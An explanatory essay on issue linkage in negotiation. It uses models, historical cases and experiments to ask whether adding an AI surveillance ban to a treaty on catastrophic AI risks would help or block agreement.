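# Issue linkage in negotiation: when added issues enable or block agreement, and the case of AI surveillance bans

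## Issue linkage and the terms needed to analyse it

Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. Governments do it in trade rounds, alliance treaties and arms talks, and a trade union does it when it refuses to discuss shift patterns without also discussing pay. Most of the research concerns international negotiation, where each state has to consent before a treaty binds it. This research offers no simple rule, because linking two issues sometimes makes an agreement possible and sometimes prevents one that was within reach.

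Suppose a diplomat wants China and other states to accept international limits on catastrophic AI risks, and her own side asks her to include a ban on AI surveillance in the same agreement. The ban is an added issue, meaning one that somebody brings into a negotiation that began without it, and it could help or hurt her. The limits would prohibit AI behaviour and uses that could cause mass harm, such as helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction or running a system that has escaped human control. The ban would prohibit AI mass surveillance, which is the automated monitoring of whole populations, and social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct and grants or withholds benefits accordingly.

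### What each side gets without a deal

In a hypothetical example, two countries, A and B, are negotiating a treaty on inspections of AI laboratories. If the talks fail, A ends up with 2 points and B with 5. These are their no-deal values, and each country will refuse any treaty that gives it less. The draft treaty would give A 8 points and B 4, so B refuses, even though the treaty would raise their combined total from 7 points to 12.

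The treaty would therefore benefit A by more than it would hurt B. A could win B's consent with a side payment, which is money or another benefit that one party gives another in return for its consent. Any payment above 1 would leave B better off than with no treaty, and A would still be better off as long as the payment was below 6. A payment in that range would bring the treaty inside the zone of possible agreement, which is the set of deals that every party whose consent matters prefers to no deal. Without a payment, the treaty is outside that zone because B prefers no deal.

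However, governments rarely pay each other in cash, as Conconi (2018) points out in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, her survey of the economics. A might instead lift an export restriction, which would leave A worse off by 1 and B better off by 3. The treaty and the export concession form a package deal, a set of issues that the parties accept or reject as a whole, so B cannot get the exports without accepting the inspections. This package is worth 7 to each country. Such trades are easiest when the parties have a comparative interest, meaning that each cares relatively more about a different issue.

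Textbook examples give each party's no-deal value, but in real negotiations analysts have to estimate it. John Odell and Dustin Tingley, in their chapter of Mansbridge and Martin's *Negotiating Agreement in Politics* (2013), use the common academic term "reservation value" and concede that analysts struggle to measure it in historical cases. One veteran of World Trade Organization talks told Odell that most negotiators don't know their own bottom lines.

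Negotiators also misjudge the other side's no-deal value. In 1977 Mexico's state oil company offered to sell newly discovered natural gas to the United States, which was short of it. Investment bankers expected easy agreement. The Mexican team asked for a price based on the world oil price, but Washington could buy Canadian gas for less, and that alternative set its no-deal value. The head of the Mexican company apparently thought the American refusals were a bluff and would not lower the price, and the talks collapsed without a sale.

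Treating a country as a single bargainer is also a simplification. A government may need approval at home from veto players, the people or bodies who can stop a deal from taking effect. Its win-set is the set of international deals that would gain that approval.

### Negotiating, enforcing and joining

Putting two issues in one agreement can mean several things. The economist Giovanni Maggi distinguished three kinds of issue linkage in a 2016 survey, and Conconi adopts his classification. In negotiation linkage, governments bargain over several issues in a single negotiation. In enforcement linkage, they respond to a breach on one issue by withdrawing cooperation on another. In participation linkage, they must join one agreement to receive the benefits of another.

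Each of these can occur without the others. The diplomat could negotiate surveillance and catastrophic risk together and still write two treaties, each with its own penalties. She could negotiate the treaties years apart, but specify that a state caught running a banned scoring system loses the safety research it receives under the other treaty. Or she could limit that research from the start to states that have signed the surveillance ban. A government might accept one of these arrangements and reject another.

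Economists have also modelled the three kinds of linkage differently, using bargaining games for negotiation linkage, repeated games for enforcement and games of coalition formation for participation. Maggi tried to bring all three into one model. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen, 2022), a master's dissertation that reviews this work, reports Maggi's finding that no kind of linkage benefits the parties if the issues have the same structure of gains and costs and do not affect one another. Where the issues do differ in that structure, any of the three may make the parties better off overall, though an individual party can still lose. A larger total gain therefore may not bring every party to agree.

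Vaaßen calls negotiating issues separately "ringfencing" and notes that states do it much more often than they link issues, even though most of the theory favours linking. They do so partly because bigger negotiations cost more and take longer.

### Linkage by choice and linkage by rule

The parties in the A and B example chose to bundle inspections with exports because that suited both. They could have signed an inspection treaty alone if one had been acceptable. A tie-in rule removes that choice by forbidding separate agreements on single issues. Conconi and Perroni (2001) stress this distinction in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations*. In their model, linkage may emerge from bargaining, whereas a tie-in rule is an outside constraint on which bargains the countries can strike.

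They asked whether such a rule makes it easier to hold a large group of countries together, using an example with three countries linked by trade and cross-border pollution. The rule can help, because it stops a country from leaving the joint agreement for a narrower pact that covers only the part it likes. But it also stops the remaining countries from forming narrower pacts in response, and the prospect of those pacts may have kept every country in the joint agreement. The rule can therefore undo an agreement that would have survived without it.

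A tie-in is one of several legal arrangements. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, compares its effects with those of two others: separation, which forbids states to use sanctions in one area to enforce cooperation in another, and open rules, which impose no restrictions.

Linkage can be both a choice and a rule. At the start of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which created the World Trade Organization, the members decided that each government would have to accept most of the results as a single package. A country that wanted lower tariffs therefore also had to accept rules on investment and intellectual property. The members had chosen this rule together, but by the end of the round each had to treat it as fixed.

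In the AI case, the type of linkage determines whether a narrower deal is still possible if the package fails. A diplomat who chose to link the two issues can drop the surveillance ban and return to negotiating catastrophic-risk limits alone. She doesn't have that option if her legislature has declared that it will approve no AI treaty without a surveillance ban.

### Tactical and substantive linkage

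People also disagree about whether two issues belong together. Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues for leverage, while substantive linkage joins issues that are causally connected, so that handling one badly undermines efforts on the other. The political scientist Ernst Haas made this distinction central to the study of international cooperation in *Why Collaborate?* (1980), though he referred readers to a 1979 essay by Kenneth Oye for the two terms.

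Haas cared less about the causal connection itself than about whether the negotiators shared the knowledge that revealed it. His later book, *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991), uses the World Bank as an example. The Bank's task was to rebuild Europe in 1945, to spur industry in developing countries by 1955, and to end poverty there by 1975. An organisation can take on tasks like these without considering how they fit together, but Haas argued that technical knowledge increasingly guided how the Bank linked issues, with industry becoming a means of reducing poverty.

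Haas also discussed a case at the opposite extreme. In the 1970s a United Nations programme linked the prices of many commodities. Robert Rothstein, whose study Haas relied on, judged the link essentially tactical, because it was meant to hold together a varied coalition of developing countries. The two sides agreed on many of the economic arguments but still disagreed about whether to act on them. This suggests that shared knowledge may be necessary for substantive linkage but not enough for a deal.

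There is some case for a causal connection between surveillance and catastrophic risk, but compliance on one issue does rather little for the other. Similar hardware and general-purpose models can serve both surveillance and dangerous projects, and a government that watches everyone can more easily silence an engineer who would have reported such a project. Yet a state could dismantle every scoring system it runs and still train a model that helps people make pathogens. It could also accept strict limits on such models and keep using its cameras and facial-recognition software, which need nothing close to the most advanced AI.

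Haas criticised the Law of the Sea negotiations for producing this kind of package. He thought they had bundled their issues prematurely, and he complained that the ocean resources had nothing in common except their location in or beneath the sea. The blog post *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011) quotes this passage in order to reject it, so the example is open to dispute. One could make much the same criticism of linking two AI issues whose main common feature is that they involve AI.

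To judge a linkage, Haas looked at how negotiators had defined their items before a session, whether they were now regrouping those items under a larger heading with more ambitious goals, and whether all the negotiators were coming to accept a core concept that justified the regrouping. "Human control over AI" might be such a concept. But whatever the governments have joined or kept apart in their AI talks so far, Beijing would have to accept it as a reason to limit state surveillance as well as runaway systems. Until then, the linkage looks closer to tactical.

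That label describes the linkage but doesn't settle whether it is wise. The export concession in the example had no causal connection with laboratory inspections, yet both countries gained from it. The label does predict how the other side will see the added issue. A government that accepts the causal argument may come to want the surveillance ban for its own sake, while one that doesn't will see it as a concession.

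### From Callières to Sebenius

Practical advice on linking issues is much older than the theory. François de Callières, a French diplomat, published a manual for envoys in 1716 that recommended linking the advantages on each side of a treaty so that they looked evenly balanced. Henry Kissinger made linkage a declared policy as President Nixon's national security adviser from 1969, tying progress on matters that Moscow wanted, such as trade, to Soviet restraint in places such as Vietnam and the Middle East. The negotiation scholar Roger Fisher had argued in 1964 for the opposite approach of "fractionating" conflicts into pieces small enough to settle.

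The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett began the formal work in 1979. According to Vaaßen's summary, they showed that linkage can replace side payments when the gains from a deal are too uneven, and warned that it becomes burdensome when many parties or interests are involved. In 1980, Haas added the role of knowledge, and Arthur Stein analysed linkage using simple game tables in which two parties each have two choices.

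Sebenius (1983) found those tables too restrictive. In *Negotiation arithmetic*, he treated the issues and parties as things negotiators choose, whereas others had often taken them as given. He identified three effects that adding an issue can have, and the invented numbers for A and B can illustrate each one.

One kind of linkage uses power to produce a one-sided gain. Suppose A threatens to cut off components that B already buys, worth 2 to B, unless B accepts inspections. The threat lowers B's no-deal value from 5 to 3, so B signs the bare treaty, which is worth 4 to it. A's value rises from 2 to 8 and B's falls from 5 to 4. B has therefore consented to a deal that leaves it worse off than it was before the threat.

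Linkage can also produce joint gain, which can create or widen a zone of possible agreement. B would refuse the treaty alone, but adding the export concession makes the package worth 7 to each party.

Adding an issue can also shrink or eliminate the zone. Suppose the same package also includes a surveillance ban that adds 1 to A's payoff and subtracts 4 from B's. A would then have 8 and B would have 3, so B would walk away. A could try to win B back with a further concession worth more than 2 to B, if it has one to offer. Removing an issue can also change the zone, so A could instead take the ban out again.

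Sebenius cautioned that complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the amount of information required can upset such calculations. A does not know that the ban lowers B's payoff by 4. If A believes the loss is 1, it will add the ban in good faith, expecting B to be left with 6 and to sign. When B refuses, A may well conclude, as the Mexican negotiators seem to have done over the price of gas, that the other side is bluffing.

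## How an added issue can make a deal possible

Two proposals that would each fail in separate talks can succeed as a package. In an invented example, country A wants laboratory inspections and country B wants lower tariffs. Compared with no deal, the inspections are worth +5 to A and −2 to B, while the tariff cuts are worth −2 to A and +5 to B. B would refuse the inspections alone and A would refuse the tariff cuts alone, but if they agree to both, each gains 3.

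Each proposal alone would have raised the two countries' combined total by 3, but one country would have gained and the other would have lost. In the package, each concession serves as the side payment for the other.

### Exchange in place of payment

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) drew on the economics of exchange to argue that linkage could rest on mutual interest, and that such linkage would let governments conclude more agreements that benefited everyone. They observed that most of the well-known linkage proposals of their day came instead from countries trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one area into others.

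Their argument holds only if the added issue favours the party that the original issue hurts, and by enough to cover that party's loss.

Musgrave (2010), in the unpublished paper *Entangling Alliances*, does not think this kind of balanced exchange is typical. He argues that the more important cases are those in which a strong state uses linkage to force a lopsided deal on a weaker one. For example, President Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by tying the limits to the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since World War II. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, whose textiles posed a similar threat, but chose not to use it.

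The Okinawa case is hard to classify as an exchange or as coercion because the answer depends on what would have happened without a textile deal. If Japan had no other prospect of recovering the islands, the United States was offering it something of great value. But if Japan expected to recover them anyway, the United States was threatening to withhold them, which lowered Japan's no-deal value.

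### Why differing priorities create a gain

Horstmann, Markusen and Robles (2005), in *Issue Linking in Trade Negotiations*, built a model of the exchange argument that shows where the gain comes from. It has two parties and two benefits to divide. They had trade talks in mind, so let party 1 be Canada and party 2 the United States, and let the benefits come from freer trade and from new rules on foreign investment. In the actual talks between the two countries, they note, Canada attached more value to free trade than the United States did, and the United States attached far more value to investment reform. The payoffs are:

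U₁ = b₁sx + (1 − c₂ − y)

U₂ = (s − c₁ − sx) + b₂y

The trade benefit has size s, and the investment benefit has size 1. Canada receives a share x of the trade benefit, the United States receives a share y of the investment benefit, and the other party gets the rest of each. Both b₁ and b₂ are greater than 1, and they measure how much more each party values a unit of its preferred benefit than a unit of the other. The costs c₁ and c₂ fall on the party that cares less about each benefit, so the United States bears the cost of opening trade and Canada bears the cost of changing the investment rules.

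The parties bargain by alternating offers, as analysed by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in 1982. One proposes a division, and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer later. Both lose from delay because a later benefit is worth less to them. In separate talks, each offer concerns one benefit, and an agreement on it takes effect even if the parties don't agree on the other. In linked talks, every offer covers both benefits, and the other side must accept or reject them together. As the loss from delay shrinks, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal.

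Suppose s = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 3, with no costs. In separate talks, the parties split each benefit in half, so Canada gets 1.5 from trade (3 × ½) and 0.5 from investment (1 × ½), for a total of 2. The United States also gets 2. In linked talks, Canada takes the whole trade benefit and the United States takes the whole investment benefit, so each gets 3.

Neither side does better by asking for more. If Canada also took a tenth of the investment benefit, its payoff would rise to 3.1, but the American payoff would fall to 2.7, and the product of the two payoffs would drop from 9 to 8.37. Holding out for that tenth would also delay the trade benefit, which Canada values most. The United States has the same reason not to hold out for a share of the trade benefit.

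The gain from linking disappears if the parties do not rank the issues differently. When b₁ = b₂ = b in this example, each party gets (b + 1)/2 from separate talks and b from linked talks, so each gains (b − 1)/2 from linking. That gain is 1 when b is 3, 0.1 when b is 1.2, and zero when b is 1.

Leroux and Marrouch (2011), in *Bargaining with Linked Disagreement Points*, reach a matching result with a different approach. In their model, a unit of either issue is worth the same to both parties, and the Nash solution gives each party the same total whether they bargain over the issues jointly or one at a time. They regard this as a defect in the Nash solution and propose another way to divide the benefits. But the combined total in their model is fixed, so no rule for dividing it could make both parties better off than efficient separate bargaining would.

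Horstmann and colleagues call this difference in priorities comparative interest, by analogy with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Ricardo showed that a country could gain from trade even if it was better than its partner at producing everything, as long as its lead was larger in some goods than in others. Similarly, a government may care more than its counterpart about both issues and still gain from trading concessions.

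### Costs, small issues and issues with no upside

Moderate costs make linkage more attractive. Suppose that opening trade costs the United States 0.5 and that changing the investment rules costs Canada 0.5. In separate talks on investment, the United States can compensate Canada only with a share of the investment benefit, which the United States values highly. The United States keeps only a quarter of that benefit. The same happens to Canada in the trade talks, and each party's total is just 1. When the talks are linked, each can compensate the other with the benefit it values less, and both get 2.5. Linking now adds 1.5 to each payoff, compared with 1 when there were no costs.

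However, one side may get all of the gain from linkage. If the trade benefit is only 0.25 and there are no costs, separate talks give Canada 0.875 and the United States 1.625. Linked talks raise the American payoff to 2.625 and leave Canada's at 0.875, so Canada has no reason to block the linkage, but no reason to work for it either.

A party can also gain from a package that includes an issue on which it can only lose. Horstmann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of a large country and a neighbour a tenth its size, whose pollution drifts across the border. Both start with tariffs of 50 per cent. The figures are percentage changes in each country's welfare from its starting point.

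| Agreement | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution control alone | +10.00 | −7.50 |
| Free trade alone | −0.77 | +21.27 |
| Both together | +9.23 | +13.77 |

Separate talks fail here because the small country refuses pollution control and the large one refuses free trade. The package makes both better off. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the North American Free Trade Agreement. Canada and Mexico saw little benefit for themselves in rules on services and investment, but without those rules a deal on goods would have had little American support. Horstmann and colleagues present this as a guess, and nobody can observe how the talks would have gone without those subjects.

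In the model, a party can do better without linkage if it loses too much on the added issue or if it can settle its preferred issue first. The model also has only two parties. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) consider larger groups in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*. They find that tying a public good, such as a cleaner environment, to another economic issue may persuade more countries to help provide the public good, but may also leave fewer cooperating on the other issue.

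### A checklist

For an added issue to rescue a deal in the way these models describe, four conditions should hold.

- The parties must care about the issues with different relative intensity. McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls the resulting arrangement of gains and losses an "offsetting distributional pattern". Two governments that both put the same issue first have little to exchange.
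- They must be able to adjust at least one of the issues if the first version of the package does not balance. Suppose that full inspections cost B 6 instead of 2. The package with tariff cuts would then leave B at −1, and it would refuse. If inspections at half the laboratories were worth half as much to A and cost B half as much, the package would give A 0.5 and B 2.
- Each must believe that the other will deliver. This is easiest when both sides perform at once. *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations*, an article on the trading of favours between states, points out that when they perform in turn, whoever goes first risks exploitation and has to trust the other. B might open its laboratories this year in return for tariff cuts spread over ten, and it could not take back what the inspectors had learned.
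- There must be no cheaper side payment. If the tariff cuts cost A 4 instead of 2, the package would leave A with only 1. Paying B 3 in cash for the inspections would leave A with 2, so A would rather pay.

The condition about adjustment matters even when parties give both issues equal weight. Musgrave gives an example in which a legislature and a foreign government can each veto changes to two policies. On a scale from 0 to 100, the legislature wants both policies at 100 and the foreign government wants both at 0. One policy now stands at 75 and the other at 25. Neither policy can change alone, because any change would move it closer to one party's goal and further from the other's. But if both policies move to 50, the overall outcome is closer to what each party wants.

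This works because Musgrave measures each party's distance from its goal as a straight line on a two-dimensional map, so one large shortfall hurts a party more than two shortfalls half as large. If each party added up its two shortfalls instead, the total would be 100 before and after the deal, and nobody would gain. In effect, each party cares more about the policy on which it is further from its goal. The parties must also be able to stop at 50, because they could not make this compromise if the only choices were 0 and 100.

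### Evidence from European alliances

The models show that linkage can help, but it is harder to find out whether it has helped in actual negotiations, because failed talks often leave no document for a researcher to count, while governments archive the treaties they sign. A study of signed treaties alone could show how often they contained linked issues, but not how often governments offered a linkage and were refused.

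In *Does Issue Linkage Work*, Poast (2012) collected negotiations over European military alliances, both successful and failed. He took the signed treaties from an existing database and searched diplomatic histories, including those of A. J. P. Taylor and Paul Schroeder, for talks that ended without a treaty. His full data set covers 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. His main analysis begins in 1860, when Britain and France signed a free-trade treaty that made such agreements an accepted part of European diplomacy.

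Poast counted two kinds of economic linkage, trade cooperation and foreign aid. Governments usually negotiate alliances and trade agreements separately, so including trade terms in an alliance is probably a deliberate choice. He looked for trade or aid provisions in the treaties of signed alliances, and for offers identifiable in the histories when talks had failed. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister Lord Beaconsfield wanted Austria-Hungary as an ally against Russia and asked how much money it would take. No alliance followed, and Poast treated this as a failed offer of aid. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, 12 of trade and eight of aid.

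Simply comparing talks with and without trade offers would be misleading, because governments choose when to make these offers. They might add trade terms only when they already expect agreement, or only when the talks are in trouble. Poast therefore matched each negotiation that had a trade offer with a similar one that had none. His criteria included the size of the smallest army involved, the number of states, whether they shared borders, whether a crisis was under way, and whether the same group had negotiated before. He then compared how often the two sets of talks ended in agreement.

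Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, according to Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. That figure is probably too high. The historians he relied on may have left out some offers made in failed talks, which would make trade offers look more successful than they were. When Poast allowed for these omissions, under what he considered minimal assumptions, the largest effect consistent with his data was 23 percentage points.

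Even that ceiling rests on at most 11 trade offers, because at least one of the 12 dates from before 1860. Matching also accounts only for differences the researcher measured. If two governments trusted each other in ways he didn't measure, they might have been more willing both to add trade terms and to sign. The result is decent evidence that trade offers helped, but much weaker evidence of how much.

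Poast later applied the same method to the years from 1815 to 1859 and found the opposite, with trade offers reducing the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He warned that the sample was very small, so the size of the effect may not mean much. He had expected trade offers to do little good in this period, because governments did not yet value free trade as they would after 1860. The result fits the bargaining models, in which an added issue helps only if the party it is meant to win over wants it, but those models do not explain why an unwanted offer would do so much harm.

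Linkage might also help a treaty last. Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility*, tested this on buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are or have recently been at war. Other governments hesitate to stand by these states because they are likely to be invaded. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those in other alliances. Third parties also attacked them less often, and their allies committed fewer opportunistic violations of the treaty. But allies may have given trade terms to the buffer states they already cared most about defending, which could also explain these results.

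In *Arguing about Alliances*, his 2019 book on the same period, Poast traces failed talks to incompatible war plans and attractive alternatives to an agreement. A trade concession may be too small to overcome these problems. Outside military affairs, Davis found in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) that tying farm trade to industrial trade encouraged Japan and Europe to open their agricultural markets.

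### From trade terms to questions of principle

Poast argues that if linkage works for alliances, where a state's survival may be at stake, it should work in many other negotiations. That inference is reasonable when the added issue is another material benefit, but much weaker when it is something such as a surveillance ban, which affects how a government rules its own people. A government can accept lower tariffs without conceding anything about the legitimacy of its conduct. Tariffs are also far easier to compromise on than principles, because negotiators can settle on a rate between two proposals.

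Even trade could look like an imposition when a country promoted it as a doctrine. Richard Cobden, who led the campaign for free trade in Britain in the 1840s, recalled that he and his allies had decided not to press the policy on other countries. They had found people abroad so suspicious of English motives that protectionists there could portray their own free-traders as partisans of England. A Chinese official who favoured limits on surveillance might face a similar accusation if the United States made those limits a condition of a deal.

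Poast's coding also does not distinguish between offering a reluctant partner a benefit and making a demand of it. In 1816 Spain wanted British help in suppressing rebellions in its colonies, and Britain insisted that Spain open those colonies to trade in return. Spain refused. Poast codes this as a trade offer, just as he would a valuable concession to Spain. The difference is crucial for the diplomat who wants China to accept catastrophic-risk limits. Britain added its demand to something Spain had asked for, but she would be adding hers to a treaty that she was asking China to sign.

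## How an added issue can block a deal, and what removing it does

Spain presumably refused Britain's terms in 1816 because opening its colonies to trade looked worse than fighting the rebels without help. An added issue can block a deal this way when one party would lose more from that issue than it would gain from the rest of the deal. It can also prevent a party from refusing that issue while accepting the rest, or make the talks so complicated that the parties misjudge one another. Sometimes the person who adds the issue wants the talks to fail.

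### An issue that costs more than the rest is worth

In the invented talks over laboratory inspections, country B would sign the package without the surveillance ban, but adding the ban leaves B 2 points worse off than no deal. The ban is worth only 1 point to country A, so A would do better to drop it unless A can find a concession that B values more than twice as much as A does.

### Losing the ability to refuse

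A party may have good reason to resist linkage even when the package would leave it better off than no deal. For example, in the model of trade and investment talks between Canada and the United States, suppose again that both benefits have size 1 and that each country values its preferred benefit three times as much as the other benefit. The United States loses nothing by opening trade, but Canada now loses 2.5 by changing the investment rules.

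In separate talks, the countries split the trade benefit, which gives Canada 1.5 (3 × ½) and the United States 0.5. Canada rejects any investment deal, because it would lose 2.5 and gain only 1 even if it kept the whole investment benefit. Canada's total is 1.5.

In linked talks, Canada cannot have the trade benefit without the new investment rules. The relevant packages give Canada all of the trade benefit and give the United States a share y of the investment benefit:

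Canada: 3 + (1 − 2.5 − y) = 1.5 − y

United States: 3y

The Nash bargaining solution sets y at 0.75, where the product (1.5 − y) × 3y is largest. Canada then gets 0.75 and the United States gets 2.25. Linking has halved Canada's payoff, so Canada refuses to link.

No other division of the package would satisfy both countries. If the United States took none of the investment benefit, Canada would get 1.5, the same as in separate talks, but the United States would get nothing instead of the 0.5 it could have had.

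Separate talks protect Canada because it can stall on investment indefinitely without delaying the trade deal. Once the issues are linked, stalling on one delays both. Canada would still accept 0.75 if the only alternative were no deal, so the dispute is about whether to negotiate the issues together. The American attempt to link them fails if Canada can insist on separate talks. Otherwise, Canada signs a package that it would have preferred not to discuss.

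The result depends on how much Canada loses from the investment rules. If the loss is between 1 and 1.5, Canada would reject the rules on their own but still gain from linkage, because the United States gives up its share of the trade benefit in return. Above 1.5, Canada prefers separate talks. At 4 or more, the loss is too large for any package to leave Canada better off than no deal, so the added issue blocks agreement.

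### Which issue to settle first

Negotiators can also take the issues in turn, finishing one before they start the other. The model gives these payoffs when neither country bears any costs:

| Arrangement | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Separate talks at the same time | 2 | 2 |
| Linked talks | 3 | 3 |
| Trade first, then investment | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Investment first, then trade | 1.5 | 3.5 |

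Each country does best when its preferred issue comes first. If trade comes first, the United States hurries to settle it, because every delay also postpones the investment talks it cares about, so Canada gets the whole trade benefit. Canada can then take its time over investment, where it has less at stake, and gets half of that benefit too. The United States does worse than if it had negotiated the two issues separately at the same time.

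The countries can avoid this by agreeing that the first settlement will take effect only when they reach the second. That produces the same result as linked talks, unless one issue is much larger than the other.

Sequencing makes no such difference when a party would never accept the second issue alone. If the investment rules would leave Canada 2.5 worse off and the countries negotiate trade first, they split the trade benefit and never agree on investment, just as in separate talks.

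### Complexity and hidden information

A party may gamble on adding an issue without knowing how much the other side would lose from it. In another invented example, a package on inspections and exports would give A and B 3 points each. A is considering adding a surveillance ban worth 4 points to itself. B would lose either 2 or 6 points from the ban, and only B knows which. A considers the two equally likely.

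Suppose A makes one final offer that includes the ban. B accepts if the ban lowers its payoff by 2 and refuses if the ban lowers it by 6. A therefore has an even chance of gaining 7 or nothing. Its average gain is 3.5, which is better than the certain 3 it would get by leaving the ban out. So A can rationally add the ban, even knowing that the talks have a 50% chance of failing.

Asking B about its cost would not help, because B would claim a cost of 6 whatever its true cost. Even at the lower cost, B would gain 3 without the ban and only 1 with it. For the same reason, B would always refuse if A promised to withdraw the ban after a refusal. A therefore has a reason to hold firm after B refuses, even if B is telling the truth.

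Additional issues also give negotiators more to keep track of. In *When less is more*, Arnold and O'Connor asked 312 students to negotiate in pairs over a class trip. Some pairs had three issues to settle and others had seven, but the maximum score was the same. The students with seven issues set themselves lower goals and made worse guesses about what the other side wanted. They averaged 737 points, compared with 789 for those with three issues. In a follow-up, 130 people recruited online imagined renting a holiday home, and also set lower goals when they had more issues to negotiate.

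Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?*, pooled results from many such experiments. Across 38,063 negotiations, they found that adding issues had no effect on the parties' joint gains up to a total of three issues, but beyond that joint gains fell. Across 21,271 negotiations, they found that the number of issues had no effect on how often talks broke down.

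People may also like a complicated deal less. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *When More is Less*, describes Charles Naquin's finding that people who negotiated four issues were more satisfied with their outcomes than those who negotiated a larger number. Arnold and O'Connor point out that the larger negotiation also offered more potential profit, so the less satisfied people had more to gain.

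However, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2024), in *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, found that beneficial agreements depended heavily on being able to bargain over bundles of issues. Their participants had to settle both a price and which issues the deal would cover. Giving them more information raised the agreement rate when there was little to gain, but it could backfire when there was a lot to gain, because people took more risks and disagreed about what was fair.

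These experiments suggest that complexity alone is a weak reason to expect failure, but none of them closely resembles a treaty negotiation. Arnold and O'Connor's students had half an hour, a sheet listing the value of every outcome, and no legislature to satisfy. Talks on a surveillance ban would also soon involve far more than three issues, including definitions, exemptions for policing, and inspections.

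### Linkage in a crisis

Hidden information matters most when the parties are close to war. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that a government may look weak if it offers a linkage during a crisis. Its opponent may take the extra offer as a sign that it would rather make concessions than fight, and so hold out for more.

T. Clifton Morgan, another political scientist, developed a theory of linkage in crises and argued that existing explanations of why it fails were inadequate. Like Musgrave, he measured each party's distance from its goal on a map. Adding an issue adds a dimension to the map, which may make new settlements possible or put the parties further apart. Morgan concluded that the chance of success depends on the characteristics of the issues and of the disputants. In a model of this kind, these probably include how much each party cares about the added issue and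 how willing it is to risk war. His approach does not support a general rule that linkage helps or hurts in a crisis.

### Issues added to make talks fail

People sometimes add an issue because they expect the other side to reject it. Legislators call this a wrecking amendment. In 1956 the US House of Representatives debated federal money for building schools, and Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed denying the money to segregated schools. Many Republicans who opposed the spending voted for his amendment and then against the amended bill. Southern Democrats also opposed the amended bill, and it failed. Political scientists still dispute whether the bill would have passed without the amendment.

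Powell meant what he proposed, but some of those who voted with him apparently wanted to sink the bill. The content of an added issue is therefore little guide to its supporters' motives. Their response is a better test when the other side offers to accept a weaker version, or to accept the issue in return for something else. Supporters who want a deal will at least consider the offer, while those who want the deal to fail will find a new objection.

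In international talks, those who control the agenda are best placed to do this. Musgrave argues that presidents can use that control to block linkage as well as to force it. *To Link or Not to Link?*, an article that tests its argument on climate negotiations, explains states' decisions to add or remove issues by what they would gain from an agreement and lose from failure. A state that would lose little from failure can risk insisting on an unpopular issue even if it would quite like a deal, so it is hard to tell apart from a state trying to sabotage the talks.

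The other side may also accept a demand that was intended to fail. In 1981 the United States offered to cancel its planned deployment of intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Many critics thought Pentagon officials had designed this "zero option" to be unacceptable. It raised the same doubts about motive as an added issue would, although it concerned the missiles themselves. Six years later the Soviet Union accepted the demand, and the United States signed the agreement.

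### When a rule forbids dropping the issue

Negotiators can often unblock a deal by removing an issue, but a tie-in rule prevents this. Conconi and Perroni worked out when such a rule helps and when it does harm, using a model of three countries linked by trade and pollution. Under the rule, a country that leaves the pollution agreement must also leave the trade agreement.

The table gives payoffs from two of their examples. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country considering leaving, and the second is the payoff to each of the other two countries.

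| Outcome | Trade matters a lot | Trade matters little |
|---|---|---|
| All three cooperate on both issues | 0.722 / 0.722 | 0.907 / 0.907 |
| One leaves the pollution agreement only | 0.742 / 0.697 | 0.936 / 0.867 |
| One leaves both agreements | 0.642 / 0.695 | 0.923 / 0.866 |
| One leaves both, and the others keep only trade | 0.607 / 0.692 | 0.859 / 0.868 |
| All three cooperate on trade only | 0.696 / 0.696 | 0.870 / 0.870 |

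When trade matters a lot, the rule preserves the joint agreement. Without the rule, one country would stop controlling its pollution and raise its payoff from 0.722 to 0.742. The others would keep controlling theirs, because stopping would lower their payoffs slightly, from 0.697 to 0.696. With the rule, the country that stopped would also have to give up trade cooperation and would get only 0.642, so it stays in the agreement.

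When trade matters little, the rule breaks up the three-country agreement. A country that leaves both agreements raises its payoff from 0.907 to 0.923, because it still benefits from the others' pollution control. Without the rule, the other two would respond by keeping their trade agreement and abandoning pollution control, which would cut the leaver's payoff to 0.859 and so deter it from leaving. But the rule forbids a trade-only agreement, and the other two would lose by giving up both, so they continue with both and the country leaves.

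The rule makes no difference in two further examples. The joint agreement survives with or without it in one and fails either way in the other.

Conconi and Perroni then tried 190 combinations of two of the model's parameters. In 37 per cent of them, the rule affected whether the joint agreement survived. It was harmful in 10 per cent of those cases and helpful in the rest. These proportions describe the model rather than real treaties, and some of the results changed when they altered how the countries divide their gains. The model also treats all countries as identical, so it cannot represent a government that objects to an issue the others want.

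They concluded that linking trade to the environment is most likely to help when the environmental problem is small compared with what the countries gain from trade. For a problem as large as climate change, they thought linking the two was more likely to hinder than to help.

### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts in long-range nuclear weapons and intermediate-range missiles when they met at Reykjavik in October 1986. But Gorbachev insisted that any deal also limit the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences. Reagan would not confine the programme to the laboratory, and they left without a deal.

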